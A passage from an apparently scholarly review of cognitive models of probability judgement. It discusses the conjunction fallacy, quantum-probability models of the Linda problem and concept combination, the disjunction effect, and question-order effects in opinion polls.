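Both models explain an average conjunction fallacy by pulling the judgement of "A and B" more strongly towards 0.5 than the judgement of A. This raises the judgement of "A and B" only if its true probability is below 0.5. If A has a true probability of 0.80 and "A and B" 0.75, error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 respectively produce judgements of 0.74 and 0.65, so "A and B" is still judged less probable than A. Individuals may reverse the order by chance, but most people should not. An experiment in which people on average judged a combination more probable than one of its parts, and gave it a probability above 0.5, would therefore count against both models. Hampton's figures for mint show this pattern (0.90 for "food and plant", 0.81 for "plant"), but they are the proportions of people who accepted mint as a member of each category, not judged probabilities.

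In the experiment by Tentori, Crupi and Russo, the violin graduate was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, yet people committed more conjunction fallacies when the added detail was music lessons. Zhu and colleagues concede that the Bayesian sampler cannot explain why people sometimes rank two added details one way when judging each alone and the opposite way when judging the combinations. The sampler pulls estimates for all combinations towards 0.5 by the same rule, which leaves their order unchanged. Costello and Watts's model can produce the reversal with suitable numbers because it handles conditional judgements differently.

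The models also have to assume that people draw new cases for each question. If someone imagined ten women like Linda and used the same ten for both questions, every feminist bank teller would also count as a bank teller, so the fallacy could occur only through a misreading or a different correction for the two counts. Reusing cases should be easiest when the two statements appear side by side, but over 80 per cent of people committed the fallacy in that version of the Linda problem.

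Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only the totals from their samples, not the individual cases. They add that people may draw fewer cases to make a choice than to estimate a probability. Some of the 80 per cent also misread the question, so the models need to explain only part of that figure. But nobody has yet shown that people who compare two statements about Linda imagine a new set of women for each.

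### Resource rationality and connected samples

Edward Vul and colleagues showed in 2014 that drawing very few samples can be the best choice when each one takes time, so people who do this may be using their time well. In 2015, Griffiths, Falk Lieder and Noah Goodman argued for judging a mind by how well it uses limited time and computing power, an approach now called resource rationality.

Suppose one of two answers is right 70 per cent of the time. A person who imagines one outcome and gives that answer will be right 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Imagining three outcomes and following the majority raises this to 61 per cent, and imagining more can never take it above 70. If imagining two more outcomes takes much longer, the person may do better to answer quickly and move on. This could explain why people in such tasks tend to choose the better answer about 70 per cent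 of the time instead of always, and why they choose it more often when the rewards are larger.

Each case that comes to mind also depends on the one before. Someone asked to name animals, for example, may say "lion" and then "tiger". This helps to explain why mentioning horses made people think it less likely that Sarah hates some types of pets. They began with an unlikely case, and the next cases that came to mind were probably similar. Independent samples cannot produce this effect, and they do not explain why the order of two questions can change the answers.

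*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) uses connected samples to model six kinds of response. After briefly seeing a cloud of 24 dots on a screen, a person might estimate the number, give a range, judge the probability that it exceeds 25, or choose between "more than 25" and "fewer". The model also covers the person's confidence in the choice and the time taken to make it. The paper's main claim is that answers vary more because different possibilities come to mind each time than because people see the dots differently. The model reproduces the direction of many known effects, but it was not designed to fit any one task precisely.

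Resource rationality is open to a version of Bowers and Davis's complaint, because almost any error counts as rational if thinking takes enough effort. Researchers can limit this problem by measuring the effort per sample separately, for instance from response times. With the Bayesian sampler, however, they still estimate the number of samples from the judgements that the model is meant to explain.

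## Quantum probability applied to Linda and to combined concepts, 1995 to the present

Psychologists who apply quantum probability to judgement use its mathematics without claiming that the brain relies on quantum effects. They replace Kolmogorov's sets of outcomes with lines and planes, so that a judgement can depend on which question a person considers first. One group uses this mathematics to explain why people think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Another group, in Brussels, uses it to explain Hampton's results for combinations such as "food and plant". The Linda model's predictions failed in several experiments. The Brussels model fits Hampton's results, but it could have fitted almost any results.

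Pothos and Busemeyer (2013), in *Can quantum probability provide a new direction for cognitive modeling?*, say they are agnostic about quantum physics in the brain. The psychological case for using quantum mathematics starts from the idea that a question can help create its answer. Aerts, Gabora and Sozzo (2012), in *Concepts and Their Dynamics*, illustrate this with a survey from a 1995 paper by Diederik Aerts and Sven Aerts. Suppose 21 of 100 people say they smoke and 31 say they favour nuclear energy. Each person smoked or didn't before anyone asked, so the probability of 0.21 reflects only our ignorance of who smokes. But some people had no opinion about nuclear energy until they heard the question. Classical probability treats both figures alike, and Aerts and Aerts argued that the second needs a different theory. The example gives good reason to expect questions to disturb opinions,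 but does not yet show that the disturbance should follow quantum rules.

### Lines instead of sets

Imagine an arrow of length 1 that starts at the centre of a page. This arrow, the state vector, represents what a person currently believes. A yes-or-no question is a pair of lines through the centre at right angles, one for each answer. To find the probability of "yes", drop a perpendicular from the tip of the arrow to the "yes" line. The part of the line between the centre and the perpendicular is the arrow's projection, and the square of its length is the probability. If the arrow makes an angle θ with the line, the projection has length cos θ, so

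P(yes) = cos² θ.

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the projections on the two lines add up to 1, so binary complementarity holds. Once the person answers "yes", the arrow moves onto the "yes" line. The same question would get the same answer if repeated, but the probabilities for other questions may have changed.

Realistic models need more than two dimensions, so an answer can also be a plane or a larger flat space through the centre. These lines, planes and larger spaces are all called subspaces. A theorem by the mathematician Andrew Gleason shows that, in three or more dimensions, squaring projections is the only way to give subspaces probabilities that add up properly for mutually exclusive answers. Modellers can therefore choose the arrow and the subspaces, but not the rule for calculating probabilities from them.

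Two questions are compatible if a single set of perpendicular axes can represent every combination of their answers. The order of the questions then makes no difference, and the quantum rules give the same results as classical probability. They are incompatible if the lines representing their answers meet at a slant, so that someone who is certain about one question must be uncertain about the other. Pothos and Busemeyer suggest that questions are incompatible when people are not used to thinking about the answers together. They add that the physicist Niels Bohr took the idea of incompatibility from the psychologist William James.

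The distributive law, under which "A and (B or C)" equals "(A and B) or (A and C)", fails for incompatible questions. In this geometry, "A and B" is the subspace that A and B share, and "A or B" is the smallest subspace that contains both. Suppose the "bank teller" line meets the "feminist" line at a slant. It shares only the centre point, which has probability 0, with the "feminist" line, and the same is true of the "not feminist" line. So "(bank teller and feminist) or (bank teller and not feminist)" is also only the centre point. But "feminist or not feminist" is the whole page, so "bank teller and (feminist or not feminist)" is the entire "bank teller" line.

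"And" has no useful meaning for incompatible questions, so the modellers replace it with "and then". In their model, the person projects the arrow onto one line, then projects the result onto the other.

### Linda on a page

In this example, "bank teller" is at 0°, "feminist" is at 45° and the arrow for Linda is at 80°. "Not feminist" is at 135°, at right angles to "feminist".

| Judgement | Calculation | Probability |
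|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | cos² 80° | 0.03 |
| Feminist | cos² 35° | 0.67 |
| Feminist, then bank teller | cos² 35° × cos² 45° | 0.34 |
| Not feminist, then bank teller | cos² 55° × cos² 45° | 0.16 |
| Bank teller, then feminist | cos² 80° × cos² 45° | 0.02 |

A person who considers feminism first gives the combination a probability of 0.34, about eleven times that of "bank teller" alone. The arrow is almost at right angles to "bank teller", but "feminist" lies between the two, so going through "feminist" first gives a higher probability. Pothos and Busemeyer suggest that people find it hard to picture the Linda of the description in a bank, and that once they think of her as a feminist, they lose some of that detail and remember that feminists have all sorts of jobs.

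Under the law of total probability, "bank teller" should get the sum of the two routes to it, which is 0.34 + 0.16 = 0.50. The difference between this and the direct judgement is called interference:

0.03 = 0.34 + 0.16 − 0.47.

Interference arises because the model adds lengths before squaring them. The route through "feminist" contributes cos 35° × cos 45° = 0.579, and the route through "not feminist" contributes cos 55° × cos 135° = −0.406. Their sum is 0.174, and its square is 0.03. Squaring the sum gives the squares of the two contributions plus twice their product. That last term is the interference, which here is 2 × 0.579 × (−0.406) = −0.47. The conjunction fallacy appears whenever the interference is negative and larger in size than the square of the contribution from "not feminist".

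The same angles can produce the disjunction fallacy. If people judge "bank teller or feminist" by subtracting the probability of "neither" from 1, and consider "not bank teller" first, the probability of "neither" is cos² 10° × cos² 45° = 0.48. That leaves 0.52 for "bank teller or feminist", which is less than the 0.67 for "feminist" alone.

### Judging the likelier event first

The model gives 0.34 or 0.02 depending on the order of the questions, so it makes no prediction until that order is specified. *A quantum theoretical explanation for probability judgment errors* (Busemeyer, Franco and colleagues, 2011) assumes that people start with the more likely event. This assumption is psychological and does not follow from the mathematics.

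The second projection can only shorten the arrow, so "feminist, then bank teller" can never be more probable than "feminist". The model therefore rules out double fallacies. It also does not predict a fallacy in every case. If Linda's arrow were at 30°, "bank teller" would have a probability of 0.75 and the combination only 0.47.

If the questions are compatible, the fallacy cannot occur, because "bank teller" includes both feminist and non-feminist tellers, as in classical probability. Most people are used to connecting heart attacks with age, yet most of Tversky and Kahneman's students committed the fallacy when they judged the two together for Mr F. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that unfamiliarity makes questions incompatible.

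In a 2013 commentary on Pothos and Busemeyer's article, Tentori and Crupi argued that quantum probability does not explain the conjunction fallacy. In their own experiment with the violin graduate, music lessons produced more fallacies than the more probable umbrella. The quantum model can reproduce this result. If "expert mountaineer" is at 0° and the arrow is at 80°, a nearly certain statement such as "owns an umbrella" must be close to the arrow, say at 75°. Projecting onto it changes little, so its combination with "expert mountaineer" has a probability of only 0.07. With "gives music lessons" at 45°, the combination has a probability of 0.34. But at 115° "gives music lessons" would be exactly as probable on its own, and the combination would have a probability of only 0.12. The modeller therefore can't use the separate probabilities to choose between the two angles.

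### Asking the two questions aloud

According to the model, people who judge "feminist and bank teller" silently answer two questions in turn. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2018), in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*, asked the two questions explicitly. They ran seven tasks with more than 1,100 French students, some of them paid. The tasks used descriptions of Linda, Bill, Mr F. and K., a Russian woman who might live in New York and might be an interpreter. Each student answered two yes-or-no questions about a description, in an order that varied between students.

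The two-dimensional model predicts that "yes" to bank teller after "yes" to feminist should be as common as "yes" to feminist after "yes" to bank teller, because the angle between two lines is the same from either side. Answers in all seven tasks violated this prediction. Among unpaid students who read about Linda, 5 of the 62 who had called her a feminist then called her a bank teller (8 per cent). In the other order, 7 of the 13 who had called her a bank teller then called her a feminist (54 per cent). Advocates of quantum models already regarded the two-dimensional versions as toy models, and with more dimensions the two percentages can differ.

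Two further tests apply in any number of dimensions. The quantum explanation of the fallacy requires the two questions to be incompatible, which should produce an order effect. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues found no important order effect for K., or for Mr F. with paid students. They counted changes of up to 10 percentage points as negligible, which is generous, particularly for K., where only 12 to 23 per cent of students said "yes" to either question. In the second test, the share of people who give different answers to the two questions should not depend on the order. For Linda with unpaid students, it was 35 per cent when the feminism question came first and 55 per cent when the banking question did. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues conclude that the quantum explanation fails in at least three of the seven tasks.

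Their counts also allow a more direct check. If the silent questions cause the fallacy, a larger share of people should answer "yes" to both questions when the likelier one comes first than answer "yes" to the unlikely question when it comes first.

| Task | "Yes" to both, likelier question first | "Yes" to the unlikely question, asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Linda, unpaid | 2.7% | 7.8% |
| Linda, paid | 2.7% | 1.3% |
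| Bill, unpaid | 10.1% | 19.4% |
| Bill, paid | 6.0% | 21.1% |

Only the second row goes in the right direction, and its two percentages come from four students and two students. A defender could reply that counts of "yes" are not judged probabilities, because someone who gives Linda a 30 per cent chance of being a bank teller will simply answer "no". That is true of people, but the model uses the same squared length for the judged probability and the proportion of "yes" answers, so separating them would require an additional theory of how people turn a belief into an answer.

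### Mint and the emergence of a concept

A rule that forbids double fallacies cannot explain Hampton's results for mint, which 87 per cent of participants accepted as a food, 81 per cent as a plant and 90 per cent as "food and plant". The Brussels group starts from the way concepts change when they are combined. *Quantum Structure in Cognition* (Aerts, 2008) gives the example of a stone lion, which nobody expects to be alive, although being alive is a basic feature of lions.

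Aerts and colleagues propose that reasoning mixes two processes. In the logical one, people ask whether mint is a food and whether it is a plant, and combine the answers. In the emergent one, they treat "food and plant" as a new concept and ask how well mint fits it. Let a and b be the shares who accept mint in each category, and w the weight of logic. The share who accept the combination is then

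w × ab + (1 − w) × [(a + b)/2 + √((1 − a)(1 − b)) × cos θ].

The first term multiplies the two shares, as classical probability does for independent events. The second comes from adding the arrows for the two concepts and rescaling the sum to length 1. Squaring its projection gives the average of the two shares plus an interference term, whose size depends on an adjustable angle θ. (If a and b add up to 1 or less, √(ab) replaces the square root.)

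For mint, ab is 0.705, the average is 0.84 and the square root is 0.157. Aerts and colleagues give logic a weight of 0.3 and set θ at 50.21°. Those numbers produce

0.3 × 0.705 + 0.7 × (0.84 + 0.157 × 0.640) = 0.87,

which falls short of the observed 0.90. With a weight of 0.3, the angle has to be about 23.9°. The misprint or miscalculation is older than their paper. *Concepts and Their Dynamics* has the same 50.21° next to a formula for the angle that yields 23.9°, and *Quantum Structure in Cognition, Origins, Developments, Successes and Expectations* (2015) repeats it. Sunglasses have a similar problem. The angle of 155° in Aerts and colleagues' paper gives 0.06 for "sportswear or sports equipment", where Hampton found 0.10. Aerts had earlier obtained exactly 0.10 with an angle of 135° and no logic at all.

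The errors do not refute the model, because changing the angle always corrects them, but this flexibility is a more serious weakness than the errors. The model also gives 0.90 for mint with a logic weight of 0 and an angle of 68°, or with a logic weight of 0.33 and an angle of 0°. The formula does require an emergence weight of at least two thirds to produce that value, so the claim that emergence dominates for mint is not arbitrary. But the formula could have matched any result for mint from 0.68 to 0.997. Classical probability allows 0.68 to 0.81, so the Brussels model covers almost all of the classical range and nearly everything above it.

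More elaborate data have not much reduced the model's freedom to fit the results. Aerts and colleagues also asked about negations. People accepted a goldfish as a pet (93 per cent), as a farmyard animal (17 per cent) and as "pets and farmyard animals" (43 per cent). The shares for the four combinations of these categories and their negations should add up to 100 per cent, but they added up to 195. The model reproduces the four shares with four weights, four angles and eight other coefficients. Other conditions tie some of the coefficients together, but each of the four shares still has its own weight and angle.

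Olives are better evidence that more than misreading is involved. Half of Hampton's participants accepted them as fruits and 10 per cent as vegetables, but 80 per cent accepted them as "fruits or vegetables". On any reading of "or", at most 60 per cent should have accepted the combination. Aerts and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge the combination as a new concept and pay little attention to the word that joins its parts. A plainer explanation is that someone who is sure an olive is one or the other, but can't decide which, may reject each label on its own but accept "fruits or vegetables". This person's degrees of belief can still follow classical probability. The explanation doesn't work for mint, where accepting the combination should mean accepting both parts.

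Aerts and colleagues conclude that departures from logic are not biases, because logic suits reasoning about physical objects, while reasoning about meanings is better suited to emergence. They may be right about "food and plant", which has no official definition. But they estimate the weight of emergence from the same answers they use it to explain. A stronger test would estimate the weights and angles from some combinations and use them to predict others.

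### Order or emergence

The two schools share a formalism but interpret "and" differently. Busemeyer and colleagues treat it as joining two questions answered in sequence, so order matters. The Brussels group treats it as a blend of two concepts, and its formula gives "food and plant" and "plant and food" the same value. The schools also locate interference in different judgements. In Busemeyer and colleagues' model of Linda, interference lowers the probability of "bank teller" alone without affecting the combination, whereas in the Brussels model it changes the combination.

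Each theory can be tested on the other's best case. The sequence of questions cannot give mint a value above 0.87. The Brussels formula can fit Linda, for whom Morier and Borgida's participants gave average probabilities of 0.83 for feminist, 0.26 for bank teller and 0.36 for both. An angle of 90° and a logic weight of 0.56 yield 0.36, but so do many other pairs of numbers, and the formula could have produced any value from 0.19 to 0.90. Because the first theory cannot fit the second's best case and the second could have fit a wide range of results for Linda, it is hard to argue that their separate successes support a single quantum theory of thought.

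### Bets on incompatible questions

Some advocates of quantum probability claim that its rules, like classical ones, protect people from a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Whether this is true depends on how the bets are settled.

Suppose a woman uses the angles above to set her prices. She values a ticket that pays $1 if Linda is a bank teller at $0.03, and a ticket that pays $1 if Linda is a feminist bank teller at $0.34. As with the commuter's tickets on her train, a bookmaker can buy the first ticket from her and sell her the second, which leaves her $0.31 down. She cannot win the money back, because she owes $1 on the first ticket whenever she collects $1 on the second. Quantum prices for facts about Linda therefore permit a Dutch book.

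The claim holds for bets on what a person *answers* when asked about feminism and then about banking. The four possible pairs of answers have probabilities of 0.34, 0.34, 0.16 and 0.16, which add up to 1. They behave as ordinary classical probabilities, so no combination of bets on them can guarantee a loss. In this order, a ticket on "yes" to banking is worth $0.50. The $0.03 price applies when the banking question comes first, and the bookmaker cannot use both prices because a person cannot be asked both questions first.

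This defence applies to opinions, such as those about nuclear energy, which the question may help to create, but not to facts such as whether someone smokes or what their job is, which are settled before anyone asks. The bets in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment were about Linda's job, so the defence does not apply to the people who preferred to bet on the combination.

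## Question order, the disjunction effect and whether they require quantum models, 1992 to the present

Quantum probability models have explained opinion polls better than they have explained the Linda problem. They predict that when a pollster reverses the order of two yes-or-no questions, the share of people who give the same answer to both will not change. About 70 national surveys in the United States support this prediction. Advocates of quantum models also cite the disjunction effect, in which people accept a second gamble if they know they won or know they lost the first, but refuse it if they don't know the result. Several attempts to replicate the effect with gambles have failed. Neither finding rules out classical probability, because Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, prove that a classical model can match essentially any answers to questions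 asked in sequence if answering a question can change a person's state of mind.

### The second gamble

Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, asked people to imagine that they had just played a game with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and offered them the same gamble again. The same 98 people answered three versions of the question, 7 to 10 days apart. The second gamble was accepted by 69 per cent when they had won the first, 59 per cent when they had lost it, and only 36 per cent when they did not yet know the result. Three separate groups of 71 people, who each saw one version, accepted at almost the same rates (69, 57 and 38 per cent).

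Under the sure-thing principle, anyone who would accept a second gamble after winning the first, and also after losing it, should accept before knowing the result. Of Tversky and Shafir's 98 participants, 40 accepted after both a win and a loss, but 26 of those 40 refused when the result was unknown. People who choose partly at random will sometimes show this pattern without breaking the principle. If they choose independently each time, and their chance of accepting with the result unknown is the average of their chances after a win and after a loss, at most 15 per cent of them would show the pattern. Tversky and Shafir found it in 27 per cent of all participants.

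The group figures also conflict with the law of total probability. The first game is equally likely to end in a win or a loss, so the acceptance rate with an unknown result should be halfway between 69 and 59 per cent. This assumes that players who don't know the result accept at the same rates after a win and after a loss as players who do.

Tversky and Shafir proposed that the effect arises because people look for reasons for their choices. A winner can play again without risking an overall loss, and a loser can hope to recover the loss. Someone who doesn't know the result has neither reason, and may not think through what each result would mean. Tversky and Shafir found that people followed the sure-thing principle once they knew what they would choose after each result.

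Prospect theory makes the same prediction if people treat an unknown result as though they had neither won nor lost. With the 1992 formulas, the options are worth:

| First game | Accept the second gamble | Refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Won $200 | 115 | 106 |
| Lost $100 | −84 | −129 |
| Unknown, treated as $0 | −14 | 0 |

Accepting is better in the first two rows and worse in the third, where loss aversion makes the possible loss of $100 outweigh the possible gain of $200.

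In another of Tversky and Shafir's problems, students had just taken a difficult exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. More than half would buy it if they had passed, and more than half if they had failed. When they did not know the result, only about a third would buy it, and most would pay $5 to postpone the decision until they knew. This is weaker evidence against the sure-thing principle, because each version went to a different group. Some students may have wanted the holiday only as a celebration and others only as a consolation, and both would have good reason to wait for the result.

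### Replications with gambles and holidays

Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos report in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles* that Anton Kühberger and colleagues found no significant disjunction effect in any of four experiments in 2001, one of them with real money. Claude Lambdin and Charles Burdsal argued in 2007 that the sure-thing principle can be tested only on people who accept the second gamble after both a win and a loss. Broekaert and colleagues disagree because individual choices are partly random. The table shows the acceptance rates from experiments in which each person saw all three versions.

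| Experiment | People | After a win | After a loss | Result unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir, 1992 | 98 | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| Kühberger and colleagues, 2001, smaller stakes | 35 | 80% | 37% | 43% |
| Lambdin and Burdsal, 2007 | 55 | 64% | 47% | 39% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, known results first | 407 | 60% | 73% | 67% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown results first | 415 | 58% | 65% | 70% |

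Only Lambdin and Burdsal's participants gambled least when the result was unknown, as Tversky and Shafir's had, and the difference was much smaller.

Broekaert and colleagues ran their experiment online with imaginary money and five stakes, from a gain of $50 or a loss of $25 up to a gain of $400 or a loss of $200. The table shows their results for the original stakes. Across all five stakes, people who began with unknown results gambled more when they didn't know the result than when they did. People who began with known results obeyed the law of total probability. The order mattered mainly for the more cautious half of participants. In that half, those who began with known results showed a small disjunction effect of borderline significance, and those who began with unknown results showed a clear effect in the opposite direction.

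Prospect theory cannot explain why the direction of the effect depends on the order. It also predicts that higher stakes make people more willing to gamble after a win or a loss, but participants became less willing. Broekaert and colleagues report that a quantum model reproduced the main patterns and that a classical model of similar form did not.

In *Replication*, Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021) repeated both original problems with 890 people. The holiday problem produced a slightly larger effect than the original (0.30 against 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1). The gamble produced a much smaller effect than the original (0.11 against 0.26), and the result was compatible with no effect. The disjunction effect therefore seems real for some decisions, but the two-stage gamble, the stricter test of the sure-thing principle, is not a dependable example.

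The law of total probability also fails in a task without gambles. In an experiment that Busemeyer and Wang (2015) describe, people saw pictures of faces and decided whether to attack or withdraw. They attacked 69 per cent of the time when they only had to decide, and 59 per cent of the time when they first had to say whether the face belonged to a "good guy" or a "bad guy". Busemeyer and Wang argue that people who have not classified the face remain undecided about it, and that the two possibilities interfere, as in the quantum model of Linda. A more ordinary explanation is that classifying a face changes how people think about it.

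### Clinton, Gore and the order of questions

In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Al Gore was. Half heard the question about Clinton first. The pollster David Moore, who published the results in 2002, found that 50 per cent called Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57 per cent when asked about him second. For Gore, the figure fell from 68 per cent when he came first to 60 per cent when he came second. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points in answers to the first question and 3 points in answers to the second, presumably because people who had just judged one of them tried to be consistent about the other.

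Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, give the full breakdown for the 879 people who answered yes or no to both questions:

| Who is honest? | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.0% | 56.2% |
| Only Clinton | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Only Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| Neither | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Same answer for both men | 77.9% | 77.5% |

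Reversing the order of the questions moved about 7 per cent of people from "neither" to "both", but the share who gave the same answer for both men hardly changed. Wang and Busemeyer showed that quantum models require this share to be the same in either order, and called the rule the QQ equality, for "quantum question".

In the simplest quantum model, each answer is a line on a page. If the two "yes" lines meet at an angle φ, the two "no" lines do too. Whatever someone answers to the first question, the probability that they give the same answer to the second is cos² φ, regardless of which question came first.

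The equality also holds when answers are planes or larger subspaces. Let s be the arrow for a person's beliefs, P the operation of projecting onto "yes" to the first question and Q the operation of projecting onto "yes" to the second. Projecting onto "no" is then 1 − P or 1 − Q. Answering "yes" twice turns the arrow into QPs, whose squared length is the probability. Since projecting twice onto the same subspace has the same effect as projecting once, this squared length equals the product of s with PQPs. "No" twice works in the same way, so the probability of two equal answers depends on

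PQP + (1 − P)(1 − Q)(1 − P) = 1 − P − Q + PQ + QP.

Swapping P and Q leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the order of the questions cannot matter.

As with Linda, the simplest quantum model wrongly implies that people who say "yes" to the first question will say "yes" to the second equally often in either order. In the poll, 92 per cent of people who had called Clinton honest then said the same of Gore, but only 74 per cent of those who had first called Gore honest then said the same of Clinton. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, derived tests of this kind, but these do not apply to models with larger subspaces. The QQ equality is a better test because it holds for both kinds of model.

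### A prediction with no adjustable numbers

Wang and Busemeyer tested the equality on four of Moore's polls and two experiments of their own. The table shows the percentage who gave the same answer to both questions.

| Questions | First order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Are Clinton and Gore honest? | 77.9% | 77.5% |
| Are Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole honest? | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| Do many white people dislike black people, and the reverse? (poll) | 82.1% | 80.2% |
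| The same, in the laboratory | 64.7% | 72.2% |
| Do you favour affirmative action for minorities, and for women? (laboratory) | 79.7% | 84.0% |
| Should the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson be eligible for the Hall of Fame? | 65.8% | 81.0% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Wang and Busemeyer attribute this exception to the information about each player's misconduct that the pollster read out before each question. The equality assumes that only the first answer changes a person's beliefs before the second question, but here the new information could also change them. The explanation is reasonable, but Moore had published the data before Wang and Busemeyer developed the model. The laboratory results are weak support because each group had fewer than 120 people, so a difference of 7 or 8 points could easily go undetected.

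Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) then ran a much larger test in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, using 70 national surveys with between 651 and 3,006 participants each. If reversing the order of a pair of questions makes "yes, then no" more common, the equality requires the opposite combination to become less common by the same amount. Across the surveys, the two changes had a correlation of −0.82, and the results lay close to the predicted line.

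This impressed researchers because the prediction has no adjustable numbers. A psychologist who fits a curve to data can usually choose values that make it pass near the points, as the Brussels group could with mint. Here the equality holds whichever arrow and subspaces the modeller chooses. Busemeyer and Wang also report that traditional models of anchoring, in which people adjust their second answer from their first, did not reproduce the survey results.

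Tull and Ozawa point out that the equality holds automatically whenever question order makes no difference. It is therefore not a sign of anything quantum by itself, and is informative only when there are order effects. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, a paper from July 2026, still describes it as a "falsifiable signature of quantum-like structure".

### People who repeat their first answer

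Wang and Busemeyer correctly argued that classical models do not generally satisfy the equality, but some do. In 2018 David Kellen, Henrik Singmann and William Batchelder published classical models of survey answers that satisfy it, and Costello and Watts derived it from their noise model, in which biases cancel.

It is easy to construct an example. Suppose that 48 per cent of people think both Clinton and Gore are honest, 5 per cent only Clinton, 28 per cent only Gore and 19 per cent neither. Two thirds of each group answer both questions according to these opinions. The other third answer the first question truthfully and then repeat the answer, perhaps to seem consistent. The results are:

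| Who is honest? | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.7% | 57.3% |
| Only Clinton | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Only Gore | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| Neither | 28.3% | 20.7% |
| Same answer for both men | 78.0% | 78.0% |

All eight figures for the separate combinations are within 1.3 percentage points of the poll. People who repeat their first answer always give two matching answers, and the others do so only if their opinions on the two questions match, so the total share of matching answers is the same in either order. The example's four numbers were chosen to fit the poll, but the equality would hold for any values.

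This version can only make opinions of the two men more alike. Tull and Ozawa describe a more general version that Ozawa and the mathematician Andrei Khrennikov published in 2021. It adds people whose second answer is always the opposite of their first, and lets the three types differ in their opinions. It fits the Clinton and Gore poll with an error of 0.75 per cent. Ozawa and Khrennikov presented it in quantum terms, but Tull and Ozawa note that it is equally a classical model, with no randomness after the start.

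The surveys therefore support any theory that implies the equality, including classical theories in which some people repeat or reverse their first answer. The quantum model was still the first to predict the equality, which counts in its favour.

### Asking the first question again

Quantum models face a further problem if the pollster asks about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again. Most people would presumably repeat their first answer about Clinton. In *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014), Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, including Busemeyer, showed that the usual quantum models cannot produce both this repetition and an order effect.

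Answering the question about Gore moves the arrow off the "Clinton yes" line, so the person might say no if asked about Clinton again. If the Clinton and Gore lines meet at 45°, the person is as likely to say no as yes.

Larger subspaces do not help. For a repeated "yes" to be certain, the arrow must have no part outside the first "yes" subspace after both answers, which means that (1 − P)QP = 0, or

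QP = PQP.

The right-hand side reads the same forwards and backwards, so the left-hand side must too. This means QP = PQ, and the order of the questions makes no difference. The same conflict arises with POVMs, a broader class of quantum measurements that allows imprecise answers.

Khrennikov and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that people repeat their answers. They acknowledged that someone who wants a bar of chocolate may change their mind after being asked whether they want to lose weight, but they thought such changes would be bizarre for questions like those about Clinton and Gore.

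Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested the assumption with 325 people and 12 pairs of issues, including abortion, immigration and approval of President Obama. Participants answered a question on a slider from 0 to 100, then a related question, then the first question again. They also had to memorise three-digit numbers, to stop them remembering their earlier answers. The spread of a person's changes was typically about 10 points, but it was below 3.5 for a quarter of people and above 15 for another quarter. As the quantum model predicted, people changed their answers more on issues where the two questions were less closely related.

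The experiment shows that answers can shift, but few people can return a slider to exactly the same place, and participants were asked what they thought "at this moment" after considering the other issue. The quantum model also predicts that people who answer the same question twice in a row will not change their answer at all. Busemeyer and Wang left out this comparison, partly because people could too easily remember their answer. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the change came from the question in between. A shift of 10 points also does not usually turn a "yes" into a "no". Busemeyer and Wang's model predicts that at most about one person in ten would change sides, so the difficulty remains for any yes-or-no questions that people answer with complete consistency.

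Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, instead changed the model by using quantum instruments. In the usual version, the subspaces that determine the probabilities of the answers also determine how the arrow moves. Quantum instruments describe measurement more generally, so the same probabilities can go with many different changes of state. A question can then change a person's answer to the next question without changing their answer to the first.

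For example, someone who trusts Gore but not Clinton might be asked about Clinton first, say "no", and then repeat that answer for Gore. Asked about Clinton again, this person still says "no". If Gore had come first, all the answers would have been "yes". The order of the questions changes the answers, but the person never contradicts an earlier answer. However, this person's state of mind is entirely classical, so the repair also weakens the case for using quantum theory.

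### A classical model for any sequence of answers

Tull, a researcher at the quantum computing company Quantinuum, and Ozawa generalized this observation. They argue that earlier comparisons between classical and quantum models were uneven. The classical models were mostly what they call Bayesian models, which cannot produce order effects because a question reveals something about a person's state without changing it. In the quantum models, every answer could change the state. Classical probability also allows questions to change a person's state, and Tull and Ozawa proved that classical models with this feature can reproduce essentially any results from questions asked in sequence.

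The idea of the proof is to let the state be a record of the questions and answers so far. Everyone starts with an empty record. At each new question, the model chooses an answer with the frequency observed among people who have the same record, and adds the question and answer to it. For Clinton and Gore, the rules are:

| Question | Asked first: "yes" | After a "yes" about the other man | After a "no" about the other man |
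|---|---|---|---|
| Is Clinton honest? | 53% | 74% | 11% |
| Is Gore honest? | 76% | 92% | 38% |

When people are asked about Clinton first, 53 per cent say "yes", and 92 per cent of those also say "yes" about Gore. Multiplying the two gives the observed 49 per cent who say "yes" to both. The same calculation works for every other combination of answers and for longer lists of questions, because the probability of any series of answers is the product of the probabilities of each answer given the ones before it.

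The proof assumes only that later questions do not affect earlier answers. Most experiments should satisfy this condition unless participants know which questions are coming. The theorem covers order effects and the failures of the law of total probability that quantum models attribute to interference. It also covers the conjunction fallacy if people answer the two questions in turn, as the quantum model of the Linda problem assumes.

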